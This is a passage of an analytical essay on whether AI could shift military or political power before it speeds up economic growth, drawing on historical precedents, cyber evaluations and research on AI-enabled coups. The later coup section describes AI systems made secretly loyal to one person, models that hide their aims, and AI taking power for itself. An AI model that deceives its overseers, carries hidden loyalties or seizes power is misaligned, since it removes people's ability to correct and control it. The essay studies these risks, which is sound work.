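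Steppe nomads are a clearer exception to the link between wealth and force. Morris found that they scored fairly poorly on energy use and very poorly on organisation and information technology. Yet before gunpowder, only the most efficient farming empires could defeat them in battle. Power shifted without faster growth when the Mongols conquered China in the thirteenth century. World output fell by about a seventh that century, according to estimates that Kokotajlo has cited. But the shift did not last as the industrial revolution's effects have. Morris notes that fully nomadic conquerors struggled to rule farming empires, so he generally based the Eastern scores on Chinese forces instead.

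### European expansion before 1700

European conquests overseas had more lasting effects. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, compares the dates of these conquests with David Roodman's series for world output. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans, helped by ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and could coerce many coastal kingdoms they did not rule. World output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution is usually said to have begun in 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

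Kokotajlo thinks that the world outside Europe had passed a point of no return by 1700. In 1000, it was unclear whether Western culture, Eastern culture or neither would come to dominate the world. By 1700, he argues, the answer was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it. Some European conquests were also very quick, such as that of Mexico, which Cortés took in two years.

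A commenter on the essay disagreed about the timing, arguing that European growth was already remarkable by 1700. The commenter cited population figures, which are a reasonable guide to output before industrialisation because the two grew at roughly equal rates.

| Period | Britain, population growth per year | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
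| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. If the world economy had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have become about 4,000 times as large, but standard estimates put the increase at around fiftyfold. The reader preferred national figures because they are more reliable than world figures.

Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth will probably speed up in a few countries first. But he replied that an observer at the time could not have recognised a new era of growth until about 1700, after the conquests. World output had grown even faster in the early fourteenth century, which he attributed to recovery from earlier disasters. The reader answered that growth from 1000 to 1500 was unusually fast even with the disasters included. Kokotajlo then conceded that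 the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought. In a later review of his essay, he says that Christiano also objected to the precedent, and that he takes the objection seriously.

The objection shows that Europe gained its power while the economy was growing, but it does not justify a growth threshold as high as Cotra's. According to the world figures Kokotajlo cited in the exchange, output grew by about 0.1% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.27% a year between 1500 and 1700. The growth rate therefore rose less than threefold, while Cotra requires a tenfold increase. The growth rate of Britain's population also rose less than threefold.

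Spain fits the objection even less well. It conquered Mexico and Peru in the sixteenth century, yet its population grew hardly any faster from 1500 to 1700 than in the five centuries before. This is not conclusive, because incomes could have risen without faster population growth. Still, a forecaster watching national growth might have had some warning of Britain's rise but very little of Spain's.

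European power therefore expanded before growth reached industrial speed, though alongside a milder acceleration. Whether the change was as large as the industrial revolution depends on the measure. Muehlhauser concludes from his six measures that no other transition in recorded history was nearly as large. But a conquest would barely change those measures. World GDP per person can stay the same when a country comes under new rulers, and the share of people living in democracies does not change when one monarchy defeats another.

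For the peoples of the Americas, who lost their independence and suffered terrible epidemics, the change was surely as profound as industrialisation. It was much less profound in China, which in 1700 was still a strong military power under its own emperor. British forces defeated China only in the 1840s, after Britain had industrialised. Europe gained part of its supremacy before growth accelerated and part afterwards, and the later part may have depended on industry. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy. The precedent is evidence that conquest can come before faster growth, but it does not show that this is the usual order or that AI could repeat it.

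### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons appeared in a century of rapid growth, but they did little to cause it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars do not generally regard nuclear weapons or nuclear power as general-purpose technologies. In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Ding and Dafoe describe nuclear fission as having few military uses besides the bomb. Developing fission did not substantially improve a country's industry as a whole, although the bomb affected strategy in many unpredictable ways.

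Nuclear weapons enormously increased destructive power. Between 1942 and 1945, the American Eighth Air Force dropped the equivalent of 700,000 tons of TNT on Germany. By 1966 a single Soviet missile could carry a warhead equivalent to 25 million tons, and by the 1970s the Soviet Union had deployed 255 of these missiles. Two governments could now devastate each other within hours, even if neither economy had grown any faster as a result.

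Earlier economic growth still mattered, since the United States built the first bombs with the resources of the world's largest industrial economy. But later countries did not have to be rich to build one. China tested its first bomb in 1964, when most of its people were very poor. A government that tracked only China's economic output would have missed one of the most important changes in China's military position.

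Nuclear weapons shifted power, but they do not meet Cotra's definition of transformative, which requires the technology to cause the acceleration in growth. A forecaster applying a growth test to the bomb in 1945 would have had to separate its effects from everything else that was raising output. World GDP per person rose almost tenfold over the twentieth century, so a growth series alone might wrongly suggest that the bomb was transformative.

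The size of the shift is harder to judge. Morris scores nuclear and conventional weapons on the same scale, and observes that armed forces fitted nuclear weapons into systems that still depended on older ones. His score for the West in 2000 combines nuclear warheads with aircraft carriers, training and supplies, so it does not show how much the bomb contributed. The change in relations between great powers was arguably as radical as anything industrialisation brought about, but the effects on work, health and everyday life have been much smaller.

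A large nuclear war could change that. Muehlhauser thinks preventing one would very probably be worth vastly more than a universal cure for cancer, which would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy.

### Electricity

Electricity better supports using growth as a stand-in. Ding and Dafoe studied it to learn how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces. They argue that such technologies make many small improvements across an army or navy, raise the output of the factories that supply it, and take decades to have their full effect.

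The military uses of electricity were varied. Armies used searchlights to guard forts at night and telegraphs to coordinate large forces. Electrical instruments let a battleship's crew aim and fire its guns together at long range. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German ships and submarines. Many people had expected something different. The inventor R. F. Gatling imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Even B. A. Fiske, an American naval officer who pioneered electrical equipment at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

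Adoption was slow, especially outside the leading navies. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but its global radio network was still patchy in 1914. Aircraft radio worked badly in the First World War, and Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Radar, which uses a property of radio waves that Hertz had discovered, became important only in the Second World War. People whose authority was at risk caused part of the delay. The American navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio because senior officers did not want superiors on land giving orders to their ships.

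Factories adopted electric power over much the same period. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919, but the main productivity gains did not come until the 1920s. Electrified factories helped countries produce weapons on a previously impossible scale. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by its end British factories were making 30,000 a year. American industry built more than 250,000 during the Second World War.

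Britain's navy had adopted some important electrical systems before the surge in productivity, while most air forces and armies did so during or after it. Power and growth moved in the same few decades, and neither consistently came first. Ding and Dafoe cite conflicting evidence on whether electrification raised productivity across the major industrial countries. One study casts doubt on this, while a later one, which measured patents instead of electricity use, suggests it did. They also acknowledge that one case can't establish a general rule.

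Ding and Dafoe cite work by the political scientist Michael Beckley, who examined hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively. This supports using wealth as a clue to military strength. It does not show that every shift in strength follows faster growth, because a comparison between richer and poorer countries is weak evidence about whether growth sped up first.

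Russia's experience shows why wealth and industry mattered so much for electrical warfare. Its navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle, against Japan in 1904, and its armed forces spent heavily on electrical research and training. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans could read Russian messages and marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

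Ding and Dafoe then compared this failure with Russia's record in submarines, which had few civilian uses and required a narrower set of skills. Russia had eighteen diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. It came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical warfare, although both efforts depended on the same Russian government, the same economy and similarly weak shipyards. Russia still relied on Germany for submarine engines, which became a serious problem once the two countries were at war.

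The comparison suggests that growth is a better guide to military change when a technology has uses throughout the economy. Electricity shifted power along with growth, mainly towards countries whose industries had already mastered it. But its effects were part of a longer process of industrialisation, and it would be hard to show that electricity alone had as large an effect as the industrial revolution. A weapon with few civilian uses can shift power without such an industrial base, so a forecaster who watches only economic output may have no warning.

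## Could AI change the military balance before it speeds up growth?

Electricity changed factories and armed forces over the same few decades, while submarines gave navies a new weapon that had few civilian uses. AI could follow either pattern. It has uses in almost every industry, but a government might build AI systems for a few military purposes and keep them to itself. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could cause an irreversible shift in power before it sped up growth.

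### One cause, two effects

Kokotajlo thinks people who worry about AI should forecast the point of no return, because they want to know how long they have left to make AI safer. He expects them to lose influence gradually rather than on a single dramatic day. The point of no return might come when someone deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier, if less advanced systems have already sent events off course.

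Faster growth and a point of no return caused by AI would both be effects of better AI. Kokotajlo thinks other possible causes of faster growth, such as fusion power, space mining and 3D printing, are unlikely to speed up the world economy within twenty years or so. The two effects may need different AI capabilities, and those capabilities may take different amounts of time to change the world. The effects would coincide only if the capabilities were closely related and the delays were similar, so Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to happen together.

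AI could overturn the balance of power before it speeds up growth, even if the economic capability comes first. Suppose AI that can speed up the economy exists in year 8 but takes six years to spread, while AI that can overturn the balance of power exists in year 10 but takes one year to have its effect. Power would shift in year 11, and growth would accelerate in year 14.

This argument is convincing, but it gives no reason to think the military balance would change before growth speeds up rather than after. Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could come just as growth speeds up, or years afterwards. A forecaster could also keep using growth as a rough guide if the gap between the two were likely to be short.

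Kokotajlo also argues that growth is a poor guide whether or not the strategically important skills arrive together. If they do, he thinks a sudden jump is more likely, and growth would accelerate only after the point of no return. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that shift power. But the skills could also arrive together slowly, roughly as Paul Christiano expects. Growth would then rise for years before anyone had overwhelming power, giving people who watched it some warning.

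### Why power might move first

Kokotajlo suggests that the skills needed to win in politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole economy. Some skills that researchers thought difficult have appeared earlier than ones they thought easy, and he thinks that could happen again.

Another reason is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might need only one very clever adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), puts the US defence department's spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion for 2025. The adviser would cost $365 million a year, less than 0.3% of that.

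Economic change may also take longer. Companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories to make them, and compete with established firms that have already paid for their equipment. Kokotajlo thinks wars are often quicker, and politics probably quicker still. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. And in a new cold war, the superpowers might hoard their best AI, so nobody could buy the technology that would speed up growth.

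Complete hoarding seems unlikely while private companies lead the field. Pruet and colleagues report that US private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Companies that spend this much need customers, though they can sell a system and still withhold its most dangerous abilities.

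Not all of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve a change in the military balance. An AI system working against its makers might only need to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the few people who call for more safeguards. That could be a point of no return even if every army stayed as strong as before. Conversely, one country could gain a large military lead over another while people kept control of AI and could still make it safer.

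Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return, according to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay. Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they could deploy each generation, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. Kokotajlo found this helpful but still thinks most of the risk from AI comes from scenarios in which the point of no return comes first.

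### How AI could upset the military balance

Allan Dafoe's list of ways AI could transform international security begins with the security of nuclear retaliation. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to hit back after suffering one. In an interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani calls this "second-strike capability" the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. One way to undermine it would be a "splendid first strike", which destroys a rival's whole arsenal at once. The attacker would have to locate every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

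Submarines are the hardest part of that task. Three NATO countries and Russia make them central to their nuclear deterrents because they are so difficult to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 scientists would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate, while the United States would still be putting its next class of missile submarines into service. Researchers are already using AI to pick out faint magnetic signals underwater and to search for new superconductors, which could make better detectors. But Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in superconductors. A navy would also have to build the detectors and spread them over a large area of ocean.

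AI could also change the balance between attack and defence, particularly in cyber operations. Mitre (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that a country could use it to disable a rival's ability to retaliate in cyberspace. He also described slower shifts as many armed forces adopt AI. These might favour forces that hide or forces that search, small numbers of precise weapons or large numbers of cheap ones, and central or local command.

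In intelligence, AI might work out secrets without stealing them. British government cryptographers discovered public-key cryptography, a way to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept it private for years until it appeared in the open literature. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could rediscover secret weapons physics in a similar way. It might also use public evidence to predict roughly what a government had decided in private. A country could lose an important advantage before it knew a rival had found its secret.

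AI might also help armed forces make decisions faster and plan further ahead. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps, in which a move looks attractive until a planner follows its consequences far enough. If one side's AI can look further ahead than the other's, that side can set traps the other cannot see. A small improvement in planning could therefore bring a sudden military advantage if it lets one side see past a typical trap. But when decisions are faster, two countries in a crisis may escalate before their leaders understand what is happening.

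These routes differ in how closely they are tied to the economy. Better undersea sensors would do little for most businesses, but software that analyses intelligence or plans supplies does work similar to what companies already pay people to do.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom devotes a chapter of *Superintelligence* to decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whoever holds such a lead does not have to use it, so it could leave daily life and world output unchanged, like the secret weapon imagined earlier.

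The military balance can change greatly without anyone having such an advantage. A country that could destroy one rival's nuclear forces might still fear retaliation from others. It might also lack the soldiers or political support to govern the countries it defeated. Kokotajlo thinks an attacker can begin with a modest lead, rather than a godlike technological advantage, and use each gain to win the next. But this takes longer, which gives other countries more time to respond.

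Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one ahead in AI, to explain why the speed of change matters. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if AI could suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a stronger reason to attack while it still can. They also describe an intermediate possibility, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Gradual progress would probably show up in growth figures before anyone became dominant, but a spike in a military skill might not.

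Governments may act on these possibilities before they are real. Mitre warns that beliefs about AGI could come to matter as much as the technology, and that a misjudgement might lead to a pre-emptive attack or an arms race. Contributors to RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller see a serious danger in the belief that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less reason to attack it. A war started over such a belief would be an enormous effect of AI, and it could happen before AI had changed either growth or the strength of armies.

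### Industry and slow adoption

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe expect the largest military effects of AI to arrive slowly. From their study of electricity, they predict that improvements in communications, logistics, intelligence and planning will matter more overall than new weapons. If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting with the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, armed forces might not feel its full effect until around the 2050s. They wrote this in 2021 and admitted that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as that AI can act autonomously.

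Even if militaries are slow to adopt AI, growth may not come first, because businesses may be slow to benefit from it too, as they were with electricity. A narrower technology can spread quickly. The US Navy introduced what is generally considered the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets. A specialised AI weapon might spread as quickly, even before industry as a whole adopts AI.

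If armed forces depend on civilian industry for AI as they did for electricity, a lasting military lead will probably go to a country whose economy is also benefiting from AI. Michael Horowitz has suggested that commercial AI might instead spread quickly between countries and narrow the military gap, in which case a lead may not last. Either possibility makes it harder for a poor country, or one with little civilian AI, to gain lasting dominance through a single invention.

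In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy. Using 2020 indicators, he gave China an average world rank of about 14 for innovation but only 47 for diffusion, compared with about 12 and 27 for the United States. He warned that a similar focus on invention alone had led people to overestimate the Soviet Union's technological strength after the Second World War.

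However, Ding said that his testimony mainly concerned economic competition. He accepted that inventing first might deserve more weight in judging military power, though he noted that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it across its branches. In a later interview, Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he said it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale in its economy or military.

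People with military experience also emphasise adoption. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an unprepared military to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a study by a former Army aviation officer, finds that AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but physical systems such as autonomous drones could be harder to adopt widely. Mitre told senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

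The strength of this reply to Kokotajlo depends on the weapon. An army that wants to use drones everywhere has to buy them, repair them, train its soldiers and change its tactics. A small intelligence unit might use one powerful cyber system with far less reorganisation. The difficulty of adoption is therefore a good reason to expect slow change across a whole military, but a weaker reason to rule out quick change in a few important capabilities.

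### Could AI win wars without being useful at work?

Another reply is that AI good enough to win a war would probably be good enough to raise output. Pruet and colleagues observe that advanced models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. Dafoe similarly notes that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, brought progress in image recognition, translation, speech and games. If one general ability underlies many skills, AI may not gain military skills long before commercial ones.

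One of Mitre's own examples fits this reply. He asked senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% in the field. Such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defence, but it would also be extremely valuable to ordinary software companies. AI might also raise productivity before it can automate all tasks, as it does in an Epoch AI economic model that Pruet and colleagues cite.

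Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI removes another part of the disagreement, because it assumes that people use the AI wherever it is profitable. In the invented timeline above, AI that could speed up the economy exists in year 8, so it would meet her definition then, three years before power shifts and six years before growth actually accelerates. Kokotajlo considers her definition much better than waiting for the world economy to double within a year.

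But the assumption of profitable use does not solve every problem:

| Why power might move before growth | Does Cotra's definition remove the problem? |
|---|---|
| Factories take years to build | Yes, because she assumes that people already use the AI wherever it is profitable |
| Regulation keeps AI out of businesses | Yes, for the same reason |
| A government hoards AI that could transform the economy | Yes, because secrecy does not reduce what the AI could do in wider use |
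| The AI costs more than the workers it would replace | No, because most firms could not use it profitably |
| The AI has military skills but few commercial ones | No, because wider use would add little to output |

Kokotajlo's case against actual growth figures is therefore stronger than his case against Cotra's definition. To establish that her milestone would come too late, he has to show that AI could shift power while still too expensive or too specialised for most work. His example is a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million. A government might pay that for help with strategy, but very few employers would.

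### The cyber tests of 2026

Cybersecurity is a useful test of these arguments because AI's abilities there have improved so quickly. No model could complete expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of these tasks.

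AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

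AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no way in deliberately left by its designers. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

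The successful attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median costs of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's suggestion that strategically important AI will at first be too expensive for ordinary work. Both models are also general-purpose systems, useful for ordinary work as well as military work.

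AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off, so the results do not describe the versions available to the public. The network had automated protection but no security team, and one common protection was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access at the start than it intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

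Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Irregular judged that attackers could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because it consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% for evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, so better hacking had not brought a comparable improvement in every skill a real attacker might need.

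The economic effects of AI have been less dramatic. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that about one person in ten worldwide used large AI models, but said that people still had much work to do to fit these systems into useful routines. World output is growing far more slowly than the 30% a year that corresponds to Cotra's threshold. So a capability with clear military uses has advanced rapidly without an economic acceleration of that size.

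This fits Kokotajlo's claim that actual growth can lag behind important changes in AI. It is weaker evidence against Cotra's definition, which does not depend on how widely people use the models. And Kokotajlo's argument is about a point of no return, which none of these tests showed.

### A capability is not yet a changed balance

A test of one attacker cannot measure the military balance, because defenders can use AI too. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article from June 2026, describes efforts to protect public services with advanced models and warns that high test scores do not necessarily predict performance in real use. If both sides find weaknesses faster, the result depends partly on whether defenders can fix them before attackers exploit them.

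A lead in AI may also be brief. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the most advanced models at cyber tasks. AISI reported in a July 2026 study that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest advances. If they do, many countries and criminal groups could acquire similar abilities, and cyberattacks could become more common without making any one country dominant.

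Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions unavailable for days. That is serious for people who need the services, but it does not change Britain's ability to defend itself or deter an enemy.

To change the balance between nuclear powers, a country would have to reach well-protected military systems, probably several at once, and be confident that the cyberattack would stop its rival from retaliating. If it was wrong, it might lose its own cities. Such an attack would require much more than the ability to break into a company's network.

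## Does a concentration of power within a country count?

AI could change who holds power inside a country without changing the country's strength relative to its rivals. A small group might use AI to seize the government. Rulers might use it to escape the checks on their power, and ordinary people might lose influence even if nobody intended it. Dafoe's definition of transformative AI covers any of these changes that is radical. Karnofsky's requires a transition as large as the industrial revolution, so it excludes most changes of government.

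### A coup without supporters

Rulers depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their decisions, and workers to keep the economy running. A general who wants to overthrow an elected government must persuade enough troops to join him. This rarely works in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, one person might take over a state without any human supporters.

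The simplest way to concentrate power within a country would be to build AI that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines an army that replaces soldiers with robots during a dangerous international crisis. The head of state is formally commander-in-chief, so he has a respectable reason to ask that the robots obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never specify which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order, including an order to stage a coup.

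AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems that do whatever he asks, then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army was using these systems to control its weapons. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought says this kind of deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that it would currently be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

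Even if no army used autonomous weapons, a few people might gain power if only they had access to the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. If many people had the same capabilities, they could stop one another from taking over. Forethought expects access to narrow because fewer organisations will be able to afford the most advanced systems, and those that can will keep dangerous capabilities from the public. AI may also replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs.

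All of this requires AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, able to surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power. Open and secret loyalties become dangerous only once armies or governments rely heavily on AI. The models that broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 2026 are much better than earlier models at hacking, which is one of the necessary skills, but hacking alone would not give a plotter control of an army.

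Once an army used many autonomous weapons, a hacker might be able to take them over. The hacker would have to break into many systems at about the same time, but the weapons might share the same weaknesses if AI from a single company had designed most of them. The hacker would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Someone with automated laboratories and factories might also build a private army in secret, which is nearly impossible today because building one takes many people a long time.

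AI could help with more traditional coups too. Forethought imagines officers who all take strategic advice from the same AI system. Coup plotters hack the system and make it tell every officer that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. This could work because potential opponents often give in when they think a coup is certain to succeed.

Most of Forethought's scenarios involve AI that would also pass a growth test, because it could replace most human workers, including manual workers, and earn trillions of dollars. Cotra's definition would count such AI even if its owner kept it secret. Adding coups to her definition would therefore make AI count as transformative sooner only if less capable AI were enough for a coup, such as a very good hacking tool combined with an advice system that most officers trusted.

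The plotters might not keep the power they seized. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same research, one reader pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. An AI with its own goals could then take power for itself. Power would be concentrated whether it stayed with a few people or passed to AI systems.

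### Rulers who are already in office

Dafoe warns of "robust totalitarianism", which wouldn't require a coup because the people who benefit may already be in government. He thinks a government may soon be able to learn a lot about someone's behaviour, intentions and friendships from their emails, internet searches and movements. It could use this information to find and break up opposition groups, and use AI to persuade everyone else. Dictators have also needed the consent of military officers to repress the public, and autonomous weapons might remove that need.

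An elected leader could gain a great deal of power without breaking the law. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every political opponent while ignoring the same offences by supporters. He could also replace officials who might refuse an improper order or report it to the press. This would be especially dangerous in bodies meant to limit his power, such as an electoral commission.

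These methods may need less advanced AI than a coup carried out by robots. Dafoe warns that politics could become a source of catastrophic risk before AI reaches human level, for example by promoting oppressive totalitarianism. Software that recognises faces and flags suspicious messages might greatly strengthen a police state but do little for economic growth, so a definition based only on growth would exclude this change.

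Governments already use some of these tools. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) describes AI-enhanced surveillance in several countries, including some that scholars often classify as liberal democracies. This shows that the technology is available, but not that it has made any government impossible to remove.

Surveillance may also have limits. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can help rulers identify opponents and discourage people from speaking freely, at least in the short run. But they argue that rulers face "a binding constraint" if they try to predict and prevent opposition on a large scale. If they are right, AI could make dictatorships cheaper to run while leaving them vulnerable to unexpected protests. That would be a serious change for people living under dictatorships, but probably not one as large as the industrial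 revolution.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. They think governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate the public and listen to it. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP.

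If AI did most of this work, those reasons would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens. A strike would do little harm if machines could do the strikers' work, and protests would be less threatening if police could predict and prevent them. People might still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws. Citizens, and even politicians, might have little effect on what the government did.

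Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. These governments can often act more independently of the public and use their wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison supports the argument, but it also suggests that the outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But the Norwegian government still depends on its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and a government with very advanced AI might not.

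People might notice that they were losing influence and still find it hard to stop the loss. A company that kept human managers could lose business to competitors that let AI make decisions faster, and a country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals. Even a sensible remedy could make the problem worse. If the government taxed AI companies to give everyone an income, people would have money to live on but would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

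This process could happen during an economic boom, and it would then count as a success under a growth-only definition. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people remain wealthy but make fewer and fewer of the important decisions. Crime might fall and public services improve. In their simple model of automation, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task.

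In a worse version, which they call "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. GDP could keep rising even then, because most economic activity would serve AI systems rather than people.

This argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in most important roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If progress stopped while governments still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power. The comparison with oil states would then suggest a weaker democracy rather than a complete loss of control.

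Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event, so forecasters couldn't watch for something like a military coup. But the lack of an exact date isn't a good reason to exclude gradual disempowerment, because historians treat the industrial revolution as a real change even though it didn't happen on a particular day.

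### How large does a political change have to be?

Coups have been common. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. If every coup that relied on AI made AI transformative, the term would soon stop being useful. A coup in one middle-sized country is terrible for many of the people who live there, but it doesn't change the world nearly as much as the industrial revolution did.

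An AI-enabled coup in a country of 50 million people would directly affect about 0.6% of the world's population, but it could matter more as an example if it gave other governments a method to copy. Britain had only about 1% of the world's population in 1800, and the industrial revolution that began there became so important because other countries adopted the same methods.

The amount of control also matters. An ordinary dictator has to pay his soldiers, keep the support of important families and avoid a general strike, and he can still lose office if his generals turn against him. If AI replaced the people who could disobey him, he would have a kind of power that no earlier ruler had. Forethought notes that he could even replace the allies who helped him take over. A practical test is whether anyone in the country could still force the rulers to change course by voting, striking or refusing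 orders.

The change would also have to last. The industrial revolution has shaped people's lives for more than two centuries, while many military governments fall within a decade. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even one with the necessary will, knowledge and resources. An automated police force and army could make a political change much harder to undo, because the soldiers and officials who might have helped to reverse it would have lost their power.

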